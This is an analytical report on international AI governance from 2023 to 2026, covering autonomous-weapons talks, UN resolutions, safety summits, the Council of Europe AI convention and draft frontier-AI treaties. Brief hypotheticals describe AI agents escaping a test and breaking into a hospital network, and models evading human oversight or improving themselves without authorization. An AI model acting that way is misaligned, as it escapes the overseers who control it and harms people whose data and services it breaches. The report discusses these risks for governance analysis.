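Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, called the result an "empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said the agreement failed to set out the steps needed to adopt new rules. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had jointly warned that without a treaty mandate, discussions would stall while armies continued to develop and deploy the weapons.

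How much the delay matters depends partly on what armies are already using. Stop Killer Robots says armies have tested or deployed autonomous weapons, including in Ukraine. DPA reported that experts say there is no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. The two accounts may describe the same drones, because people disagree on whether a loitering munition that finds its own target after a person launches it is autonomous.

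The stronger argument about delay, which holds however that dispute is settled, is that governments are less willing to ban weapons their armies already rely on. They agreed to ban blinding lasers before any army relied on them, but many refused to give up landmines that were already part of their defences. If armies organise their air defence or drone units around autonomous targeting by 2028, their governments will have more to lose from a prohibition than they have today. These earlier cases support Løvold, who told AFP that it may become much harder to get rules in the future.

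The new mandate could also slow work elsewhere. No rule stops the 98 states from beginning a treaty outside the CCW next year, but a hesitant government can now say it wants to see what the Group produces first. Opponents of a treaty benefit from this even if they never use their veto in 2028.

Critics are therefore probably right that the compromise led to delay, but they have not shown that the CCW could have produced anything better that night. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could have refused the final text, as about fifty states refused a weak protocol on cluster munitions in 2011. But those states already had their own treaty, and the supporters had no such alternative that Saturday morning.

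### What one state can block

The consensus rule gives each party several chances to stop a binding rule:

| Step | What a single state can do |
|---|---|
| Adopting the agenda | Hold up formal work, as Russia did on 16 November |
| Agreeing the mandate | Insist on removing words, as Russia did with "negotiate" |
| Drafting in the Group, 2027 and 2028 | Block any paragraph or the whole instrument |
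| Recommending a legal form, 2028 | Prevent the Group from recommending a protocol |
| Adopting a protocol | Block adoption, even if the Group has recommended it |
| Ratifying | Stay out, but not stop other states from joining |

A state that opposes a protocol needs to block only one of the steps before ratification. It also does not have to use its veto openly, because delegations that know a word will be unacceptable to one government may replace it before anyone formally objects. This makes it hard to tell afterwards who opposed what.

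The consensus rule still leaves the majority some influence. Russia weakened the November mandate but did not prevent one, and the United States accepted a shorter timetable than it wanted. One reason may be that a complete failure would have encouraged other states to move to a forum where they could vote. Belgium had warned in October that failure to agree a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW. A government that wants to keep control of the subject therefore has a reason to prefer slow talks under the consensus rule to no talks.

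### If there is no protocol in 2028

A group of states could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions, and neither Russia nor the United States could block the text. Human Rights Watch recommended this route in 2021, and Løvold now argues that states serious about protecting people will have to take it. The group would first need a government willing to host and pay for the talks. As with the earlier treaties, the main military powers would probably not take part.

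Alternatively, the General Assembly could vote to start negotiations. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots named the Assembly as a possible forum if the CCW failed to agree. Every UN member could take part, including those that have not joined the CCW. The cybercrime convention began this way, and its Western opponents joined the talks. The United States and Russia would have less reason to join these talks, because the treaty would restrict their own armed forces. Sponsors also could not count on all 163 states that voted for negotiations in October, since some may have done so only because the talks would take place in the CCW.

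The parties could also adopt the Group's text as voluntary guidelines, which is what the United States wanted from the beginning. This is the easiest way to get the military powers to accept a detailed document. The guidelines could include useful measures, such as limits on how long a weapon may search for targets, and some armies might adopt them. But Human Rights Watch objected in 2021 that voluntary measures would open the way to widespread use of the weapons. Governments that wanted to avoid a treaty could also cite the guidelines as proof that the CCW had dealt with the problem.

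The parties may extend the mandate again, as they did in 2021, 2023 and 2026. An extension would also need consensus, but it requires less of opponents than any other choice. Supporters who had spent two years on a draft might also be reluctant to abandon it.

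## Resolutions and declarations on artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2026

The CCW deals with AI only where it controls a weapon. Since 2023, governments have also adopted texts on AI in general, on its military uses, and on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. None of these texts is legally binding, unlike the treaty on AI that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024. Most of them do not define "artificial intelligence", and the UN's main texts on AI in general do not cover military uses.

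### "Safe, secure and trustworthy"

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, number 78/265, on 21 March 2024. It took no vote, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) reports that the United States proposed the text and that China and 122 other countries co-sponsored it. The draft printed ten days earlier listed 55 sponsors, not including China.

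The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) describes at length the qualities of good AI systems but does not define AI. For the purposes of the resolution, "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems are AI systems "in the non-military domain" that are, among other things, human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical and inclusive. The same sentence lists eleven stages in a system's life, from "pre-design" to decommissioning. Readers cannot tell from this description whether a particular program counts as AI.

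The missing definition could matter in one paragraph, where the Assembly calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, but it makes little practical difference. Suppose a welfare office stops payments to thousands of families because a fixed formula in a spreadsheet has wrongly marked them as fraudsters. The office could argue that the paragraph does not apply because the formula is ordinary arithmetic, an argument it could not make if it had used a machine-learning model. Human rights law applies to the office in either case.

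Some of the adjectives are also very hard to satisfy if read literally. Engineers cannot fully explain why a large language model gives a particular answer, so no such model would be "explainable" in that sense. Delegates did not have to decide whether these models qualify, because no provision of the resolution depends on it.

The drafters cited UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which avoids a single definition on the grounds that it would have to change with the technology. They could instead have used the OECD's definition of an AI system, which that group of mostly wealthy democracies had revised in November 2023. Leaving AI undefined is reasonable in a text of broad principles, but it would be a poor choice in a text that imposes duties.

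The Assembly's resolution mostly "encourages" states to act, often "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities. It is hard to name anything that a government has had to do because of it. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, gave it too much credit when she told the Assembly that its members had "chosen to govern artificial intelligence rather than let it govern us".

### The scientific panel and the global dialogue

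On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, again without a vote. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which states had agreed on a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact. The panel has 40 members, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

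Negotiators strengthened the military exclusion in successive drafts. The second draft only described the Compact as setting out actions "in the non-military domain". The third added that the resolution "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. The fourth, dated 17 July, extended the exclusion to the "activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". Under the second draft, the panel's scientists could have argued that nothing stopped them from studying military AI, but the fourth draft ruled out that argument.

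The drafters did not say where the military domain begins, and many AI systems have both civilian and military uses. A hospital's technicians and an army's hackers could use the same model to look for flaws in software. The panel could probably assess the danger to hospitals, but it would have less justification for discussing the army's use of the model.

Neither the panel nor the dialogue can make rules. The panel is meant to summarise existing research every year without prescribing policy, and the dialogue is meant to bring governments and others together to talk. The UN launched the dialogue on 25 September 2025 and planned its first full session for 2026, according to IISD's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance*.

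In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach, although the United States had let the resolution creating it pass by consensus six months earlier.

### The Russian resolution of November 2026

Russia proposed its own resolution on AI governance in the autumn of 2026, and the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved it in late November by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while Russian reports, including Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*, give 42. The plenary Assembly was due to vote in December.

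The Russian text has much in common with the American resolution adopted by consensus in 2024. Both leave out military uses. Kommersant quotes a line from the Russian text that requires respect for human rights throughout the "life cycle" of AI systems, which is almost word for word from the American one. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the Russian text. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar voted in favour, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026).

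The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the discussions there had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. None of these objections was about how the text described AI. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, accused Western states of using tricks to postpone important decisions.

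The two resolutions differed, however. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) reports that the Russian text warned against a handful of companies and states monopolising AI, which Americans could easily take as a reference to them. Vedomosti also mentions a Chinese resolution of July 2024 on giving developing countries more access to AI, which 140 states backed. The Assembly adopted it without a vote and with American support. A resolution on sharing the benefits of AI could therefore still win general agreement in 2024, even when it came from a rival of the United States.

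### A military text that defines its terms

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. The declaration defines AI as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence" and describes autonomy as involving a system operating "without further human intervention after activation".

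Both definitions are very broad. A landmine operates without further human intervention once a soldier has armed it, so it has autonomy in this sense. Software that plans supply routes for lorries counts as AI. The definitions are also tentative, since the declaration defines the terms only as they "may be understood" for its purposes. A defence ministry could accept them easily because the declaration's measures are voluntary. Under these measures, states should review the legality of new weapons, train operators, test systems, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

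The February version also included a commitment that states should keep humans in control of actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The final text defined AI but left out this commitment, which was the easiest to state as a clear limit.

More than fifty states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. Endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 and formed working groups to share experience. The United States had little to change, because the Pentagon had adopted principles on AI in 2020 and updated its directive on autonomous weapons a month before the declaration's launch. Smaller armed forces without such policies may have gained more, although the meeting is not evidence that any of them changed how they use AI.

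### The General Assembly's military resolutions

Resolution 79/239 of December 2024 addressed military AI separately from the Assembly's work on autonomous weapons. The First Committee had approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Russia and North Korea voted against. The text encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI but did not define AI.

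The Netherlands and South Korea proposed a new version in 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* records that the committee approved it by 163 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The plenary adopted it as resolution 80/58 with 167 votes in favour. Burundi, Israel and the United States joined Russia and North Korea in voting against.

The United States had supported the 2024 text, but it now said that the resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The most obvious explanation for the changed vote is the change of president in January 2025, but the resolution had changed too. In the passage UNODA quotes, the Assembly decided to hold three days of "informal exchanges" in Geneva, where states could discuss proposals for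 norms and "next steps". An official who feared a treaty could see such a meeting as a step towards one, even though the meeting had no power to negotiate it.

The Geneva exchange on military AI took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls it the first gathering of its kind under UN auspices. The resolutions have required more of UN officials than of governments. The Secretary-General published his first report on military AI in 2025, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. The disarmament office had to organise the Geneva meeting and write a summary for the First Committee, but states did not have to attend.

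A resolution on nuclear weapons that Mexico proposed in 2025 was more divisive. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It "demanded" that states maintain human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI, according to the United Nations record. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, although all three had declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

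The wording may explain some of this. The three governments' pledge covered actions critical to a decision on use, while Mexico's text covered whole systems, which could include software that routes messages between bases. Its verb was also unusually strong for an Assembly resolution. But the three governments have long resisted the Assembly majority's attempts to tell them how to manage their arsenals, and they might have voted the same way on a narrower text.

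### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands began a series of conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, with South Korea as its partner. Each ended with a voluntary text that governments could endorse:

| Conference | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 | Yes | No |
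| A Coruña, February 2026 | Recommendations | 35 | No | No |

The 2023 call to action mainly invited further discussion of responsible use. The 2024 blueprint was more specific and restored the sentence on human control over nuclear decisions that the United States had removed from its own declaration. China did not endorse the blueprint. In A Coruña, governments were asked to assess the risks of military AI in more detail. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that only 35 of the 80 states represented agreed to the recommendations.

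The numbers only partly support a link between more detail and fewer signatures, because the blueprint was more detailed than the call to action and had about as many endorsements. Endorsements fell steeply in 2026, after American policy had changed, and some allies may have preferred not to sign without the United States. At the conference, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear falling behind adversaries that do not accept them. A vaguer text would not remove that fear, but governments could sign such a text without acting on it.

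The Netherlands and South Korea had won 167 votes for a resolution at the UN only two months before A Coruña, but a defence ministry commits to less when its country votes for a resolution than when its country endorses recommendations for its own armed forces.

### Frontier AI, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and three more followed. The table shows how the main statement changed at each of them:

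| Summit | Subject | Language on danger | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Frontier AI | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 states and the EU, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Frontier AI, with examples of dangerous capabilities | "severe" risks, with thresholds still to be set | 27 states and the EU, without China |
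| Paris, February 2025 | AI in general | Safety as one aim among many | About 60 states and organisations, including China and India, without the United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI in general, especially access to its benefits | Security and trust as a basis for those benefits | 86 states and two organisations, including the United States, Britain and China |

The Bletchley Declaration describes frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models, and some narrower ones, that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". If "today" means November 2023, the category now includes many cheap models that nobody would call frontier. If it means the day someone reads the declaration, the category stays small but its members keep changing, and a model can leave it without becoming less dangerous. The declaration gave such models no special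 legal treatment, so governments did not need to choose between these readings.

In Seoul, ministers gave examples of what worried them, such as a model that could help a terrorist group make biological weapons or one that could evade human oversight. They agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk but did not set any. Sixteen companies separately promised to publish their own thresholds. China sent a delegation but did not sign the ministers' statement.

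The Paris statement called for AI to be inclusive, open and sustainable, among other things, but did not repeat the warning about catastrophic harm. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the United States did not sign. Britain did not sign either. Its government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. If that was the real reason, Britain withheld its signature partly because the statement was vague. Some observers suspected that Britain did not want to break with Washington.

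A year later, both governments signed the New Delhi declaration, which called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and presented its initiatives as voluntary. At the summit, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His statement did not contradict the declaration, because the declaration did not create any global governance.

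The Bletchley summit had the clearest practical results. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models, and governments commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. But Britain announced its institute before the summit began, and the United States announced its own before the summit ended, so the declaration did not cause either decision. The summit probably gave both governments a deadline. Later declarations had more signatories but are harder to connect to comparable results.

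### "Super intelligence" or "artificial intelligence"

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to hold regular talks on AI. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two countries would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, instead called them an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports.

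Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like his new name for the technology. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. Its foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could seek consensus as the technology developed, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

Trump meant the phrase as a better name for AI as a whole, so the two governments seem to be discussing the same thing, and each can use its own word at home. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than humans in almost every field. Using the word in that sense could make the scope of the talks much narrower.

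They also agreed on a channel for communicating about "AI-related incidents". If software agents belonging to an American company escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, for example, US officials might regard this as a company's accident and Chinese officials as an attack. They could use the channel before settling which it was, much as they can already use the UN's directory of contacts after a cyber incident. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said future talks could cover protocols for responding to uncontrollable AI agents, as well as the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Such protocols would need more precise terms than "AI-related incidents", because officials would have to know which events required them to call.

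### How far vagueness explains the signatures

China's decisions to sign show almost no relation to whether a text contained a definition, so its record gives little support to the idea that leaving out definitions attracts signatures. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which describes its subject in some detail, and the Paris statement, which does not. It did not join the American military declaration, which defines AI, or the REAIM blueprint, which does not.

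American support for these texts varied more with the administration than with the wording. Under Joe Biden, the United States proposed or accepted nearly all of them, whether or not they defined AI. Under Donald Trump, it voted against the UN's resolution on military AI and against its scientific panel, and refused to endorse the Paris and A Coruña texts.

New Delhi is the exception, and the best evidence that soft wording can help. The US administration had refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi, where the text contained nothing that its officials would have had to defend as regulation. Politics may also have helped, since Washington had announced a trade deal with India earlier that month. Even if the wording was decisive, it was acceptable because it lacked commitments, not because it lacked a definition. The administration could sign the declaration and still reject global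 governance of AI in the same week, so it had little reason to argue about what "AI" means.

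## The Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence

The Council of Europe's convention on AI will bind the states that ratify it once it enters into force, unlike the resolutions and declarations of 2023 to 2026. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. The treaty is formally a framework convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. Eleven states from outside the organisation took part in the drafting, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, but China did not.

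The convention defines AI in some detail. Negotiators had largely settled the definition by December 2023, while they were still arguing over scope. They made their main concessions on who must follow the rules and what the rules require.

### The definition of an AI system

Article 2, in the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), defines an AI system by what it does. The definition has five elements:

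- It is a "machine-based system", so a clerk working through a paper checklist does not count.
- It has "explicit or implicit objectives". An engineer may write the goal down, or the system may pick it up from examples.
- It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", which means that it works out at least part of the method for itself.
- Its outputs are things "such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions". The list is open.
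- Those outputs "may influence physical or virtual environments", such as a factory floor or a web page.

The definition's second sentence adds that AI systems vary in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment. A model that stops learning before deployment can therefore still count as an AI system.

The drafters took this wording from the definition that the OECD had revised on 8 November 2023. They wanted agreements on AI to use the same terms, according to the official explanatory report, also published by the Council of Europe (2024). The report contrasts AI with simpler software that only follows rules written by people. Whether a program counts therefore depends mostly on the word "infers":

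| System | Does it infer? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formula | No, a person wrote every step | Outside |
| Spam filter with a list of banned words | No, an engineer chose the words | Outside |
| Spam filter trained on messages that users marked as junk | Yes, it learned what junk looks like | Inside |
| Large language model | Yes, it generates text from patterns learned in training | Inside |

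A harder case is a spreadsheet formula whose weights came from a statistical analysis of past cases. The formula is simple arithmetic when an official uses it, but no person chose the weights. A welfare office could argue that the formula infers nothing, while a family that lost its benefits could argue that the inference took place when the weights were calculated.

A system can meet the definition and still fall outside the convention, which covers only activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A trained spam filter rarely does that in a private mailbox, but it could at an immigration office if it discarded emails from asylum seekers.

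An earlier draft, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), had a different definition, covering algorithmic systems that used statistical or other mathematical techniques to do work normally requiring human intelligence, and that assisted or replaced human judgment. A fixed formula for detecting benefit fraud might have qualified, so the OECD wording probably narrowed the definition a little.

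The change does not seem to have delayed the negotiations. In the draft of 18 December 2023, reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the new definition has no square brackets. The article on scope still has three rival versions, with four more for national security.

### Defence and national security

Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the convention altogether. The phrase comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute, and the January 2023 draft had a similar exclusion. A military drone that chooses its own targets is an AI system under Article 2, but the convention does not regulate it. IHL still applies to it, and any new rule would have to come from another forum, such as the CCW.

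The January 2023 draft had no exemption for national security, but under the final text a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests. The exemption applies to intelligence agencies and to companies working for them. The convention still covers ordinary police work unless it involves national security. For example, the convention applies when police use face recognition to find a burglar, but the government can claim the exemption when they use it to follow a suspected foreign spy. A government might also try to claim the exemption for watching a protest.

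Three of the four versions in the December draft limited the exemption to "essential" security interests and applied it only "if" the activities complied with international law. The final text drops "essential" and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". Under the earlier wording, a government that violated human rights law would have lost the exemption, but it is less clear that it would under the final text.

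In a joint statement reported in ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), civil society groups had asked for a treaty without blanket exemptions for defence or security. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* attributes the exemptions to the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU and wanted the treaty to match the EU's AI Act.

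### The choice on private companies

The drafters changed their approach to companies twice. The first draft, from 2022, covered only AI used by the public sector, according to Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Several governments asked for companies to be included, and the January 2023 draft applied to both public and private actors. By that June, the United States was leading a push to exclude companies, according to the Euractiv report *EU’s AI ambitions at risk*.

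Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. The United States wanted the treaty to cover companies only if their government opted in, while the EU preferred to cover them unless their government opted out. American technology associations wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken to oppose binding duties for companies, according to SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*. A rival letter from the Center for AI and Digital Policy urged him not to support an exemption.

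The final text is a compromise between the two defaults. Each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" and declare how it will do so. It can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, these measures can be voluntary and need not include a new law. A party can change its declaration at any time. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* described the compromise as letting states "pick and choose".

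Suppose a bank uses a trained model to reject loan applications. If its government has applied the convention's obligations to companies, it must adopt or maintain measures that give rejected customers a way to complain and enough information to contest the decision, at least where human rights law already requires a remedy. If the government has chosen other appropriate measures instead, it might encourage banks to follow a code of conduct. Norway has chosen to apply the obligations, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures.

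### "Adopt or maintain" and other verbs

Most of the convention's duties begin with "Each Party shall adopt or maintain measures". These duties are binding, but "maintain" lets a government rely on laws it already has. The explanatory report says that existing and new measures may be equally sufficient, and that official guidance, circulars and court decisions can count. Other articles are weaker, since parties take measures to promote reliability "as appropriate" and each is "called upon" to set up supervised environments for testing.

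The January 2023 draft used firmer language in several places:

| Subject | Draft of January 2023 | Final text of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the convention | "necessary measures in its domestic legislation" | "legislative, administrative or other measures" |
| Human review of AI decisions that affect rights | A right | Procedural guarantees in line with existing law |
| Knowing that one is dealing with a machine | A right | Parties "seek to ensure" it |
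| Harm caused by AI | "legal liability" | "accountability and responsibility" |
| Moratorium or ban on certain uses | National law must make one possible | Each party must assess whether one is needed |
| Reports to the other parties | None | The first within two years |

The last row shows that governments also added something. The committee's chair had prepared the January draft with the secretariat. Governments had not agreed to that draft, so the table does not show them breaking promises.

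It is also hard to tell who asked for most of these changes. The committee admitted 68 observers from civil society and industry, but Statewatch cites a report that the drafting moved to a closed group at the request of the United States, which did not want countries' positions to become public.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. It then enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month waiting period. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January 2027, for example, the treaty would take effect on 1 May.

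Twenty states and the EU had signed the convention by late October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the EU had ratified it. The European Parliament approved ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. The EU then ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, described in CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention*. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, three of them from members. None of the EU's member states has signed separately.

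All five governments that had threatened to stay out signed after the compromise on companies, which suggests that the compromise mattered. Britain, Israel and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. None of the five has yet ratified the convention, so it does not bind them. The United States signed under the Biden administration, and ratification looks unlikely under the current government, which says it rejects global governance of AI.

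### What a frontier AI developer would have to do

The convention binds its parties, which may be states or the EU, but not companies. A developer's duties would therefore depend on how each party chose to cover the private sector.

The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If a company trains a frontier model, uses it internally for several months and then sells access to it, most of the training would be exempt. It is less clear whether the internal use would be exempt, because the company's staff are already using the model but nobody else can. A test in which the model could break into a hospital's patient records would not be exempt.

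Article 16 becomes relevant once the model is on sale. It requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent, mitigate and document risks. "Where appropriate", these measures must also require testing before a system's first use and after significant changes. A party that applied this article to companies could oblige the developer to test the model and keep records, while one that chose other measures might accept the developer's own safety policy.

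Article 16 treats a frontier model like any other AI system. The convention sets no threshold of computing power or capability for stricter duties, and it does not mention risks such as help with making biological weapons. Those risks could still fall under Article 16, since such weapons threaten the right to life. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the eight jurisdictions in its sample that negotiated or signed the convention acquired no obligation aimed at general-purpose AI. A developer selling in the EU does face specific duties, but under the AI Act.

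### Whether the convention can grow

Critics argue that a state can comply without changing its law much. The explanatory report largely supports them, because it states that no provision is intended to create new human rights obligations. The EU's data protection supervisor called the text a "missed opportunity", according to CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty*. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that the unclear scope makes the law less predictable, a serious problem when companies develop so much of the technology.

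Supporters regard the same flexibility as useful. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, praised the flexibility because it lets states fit the measures to their own legal systems, according to the news site Meta.mk. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) also considers the flexible, technology-neutral principles a strength, but expects the exemptions for security and most private activity to limit the convention's effect.

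The critics' argument is strongest for the EU, which already has the AI Act. A state without comparable laws would need an independent body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance and a way for people to complain, and it would have to report regularly to the other parties. These would be new obligations, but they are procedural and do not prohibit any particular use of AI.

Supporters also expect the convention to become stricter over time, much as the Montreal Protocol added specific duties to a general treaty on the ozone layer. The preamble says that further instruments may supplement the convention. Once the convention is in force, a conference of the parties can recommend how to interpret it and consider additions. The drafters expected that governments that had not applied the obligations to companies would develop their approach later.

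Amending the convention will be difficult, because an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. A protocol binding only the states that join it would avoid this problem, and willing governments could use one to set firm duties for companies. But the states that insisted on a choice about companies could stay out, and they include the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. A protocol is also unlikely to extend the convention to military AI, because the Council of Europe's statute excludes national defence from the organisation's work.

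## Frontier AI: draft treaties and the thresholds that set their scope

The Council of Europe's convention treats the most powerful AI models like any other AI system. As of early December 2026, no binding international rule limits how powerful a model a company or government may train. Researchers and campaigners have drafted such limits, and a few legislators have introduced bills. Each draft has to identify dangerous systems early enough to stop them, usually before anyone knows what they can do.

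Britain has come closest to a government proposal. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists four safeguards: humans keep control of AI systems, developers report risks and incidents, independent experts assess how companies manage the risks, and the public benefits. As reported, none specifies which systems it covers. Few people know what form the compact would take, and the US administration resists international regulation, according to a Politico analysis relayed by enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead this effort but needs the United States and China to join. Those two governments have agreed to hold talks and keep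 a channel open for incidents, but have not agreed on any limits for the models.

### Three proposals

Treaty drafts date back to at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Three later proposals define their subject in very different ways.

In the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, more than 300 prominent figures ask governments to agree on a set of prohibitions by the end of 2026. Two months later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, published a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think that only a long halt would make the risk from superintelligence acceptable. A British bill of September 2026, described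 in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), is national legislation but is also meant to promote an international ban.

The thresholds in the table are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model. The number 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros.

| | Red lines call | MIRI draft | British bill |
|---|---|---|---|
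| Object | Dangerous uses and behaviours, with examples | Superintelligence, and work that leads towards it | Superintelligence, and inputs that could help produce it |
| Trigger | Left to later talks | Training above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of an existing model; monitoring from 10^22 | A system's ability to defeat human authorities and seriously damage British security |
| Duty | Prohibit whatever crosses an agreed line | Ban such training, restrict related research, keep large groups of chips at declared sites | Ban development, deployment and operation; restrict the inputs |
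| Verification | An independent body, perhaps modelled on the IAEA | Inspectors, cameras, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies | Monitoring of the inputs |
| Sponsor | The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society | MIRI, without a government | ControlAI, a non-profit, and Alex Sobel MP |

The organisers of the red lines call do not endorse any particular line, and leave the wording to scientists and diplomats. They report that the same six areas of risk came up at every workshop they held, but the agreement is only on topics. Their examples would still need much drafting. One would prohibit systems that significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". A manager who tells a model to rewrite its own training code has authorised the improvement, even if nobody reads the changes. Another example covers models that find and exploit software flaws faster than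 defenders repair them, so whether a model crosses the line depends partly on how quickly other people install updates.

The organisers describe red lines as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese leaders that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. But its examples also include a ban on weapons that kill people without meaningful human control, and in November the CCW's parties could not agree even to negotiate prohibitions on such weapons.

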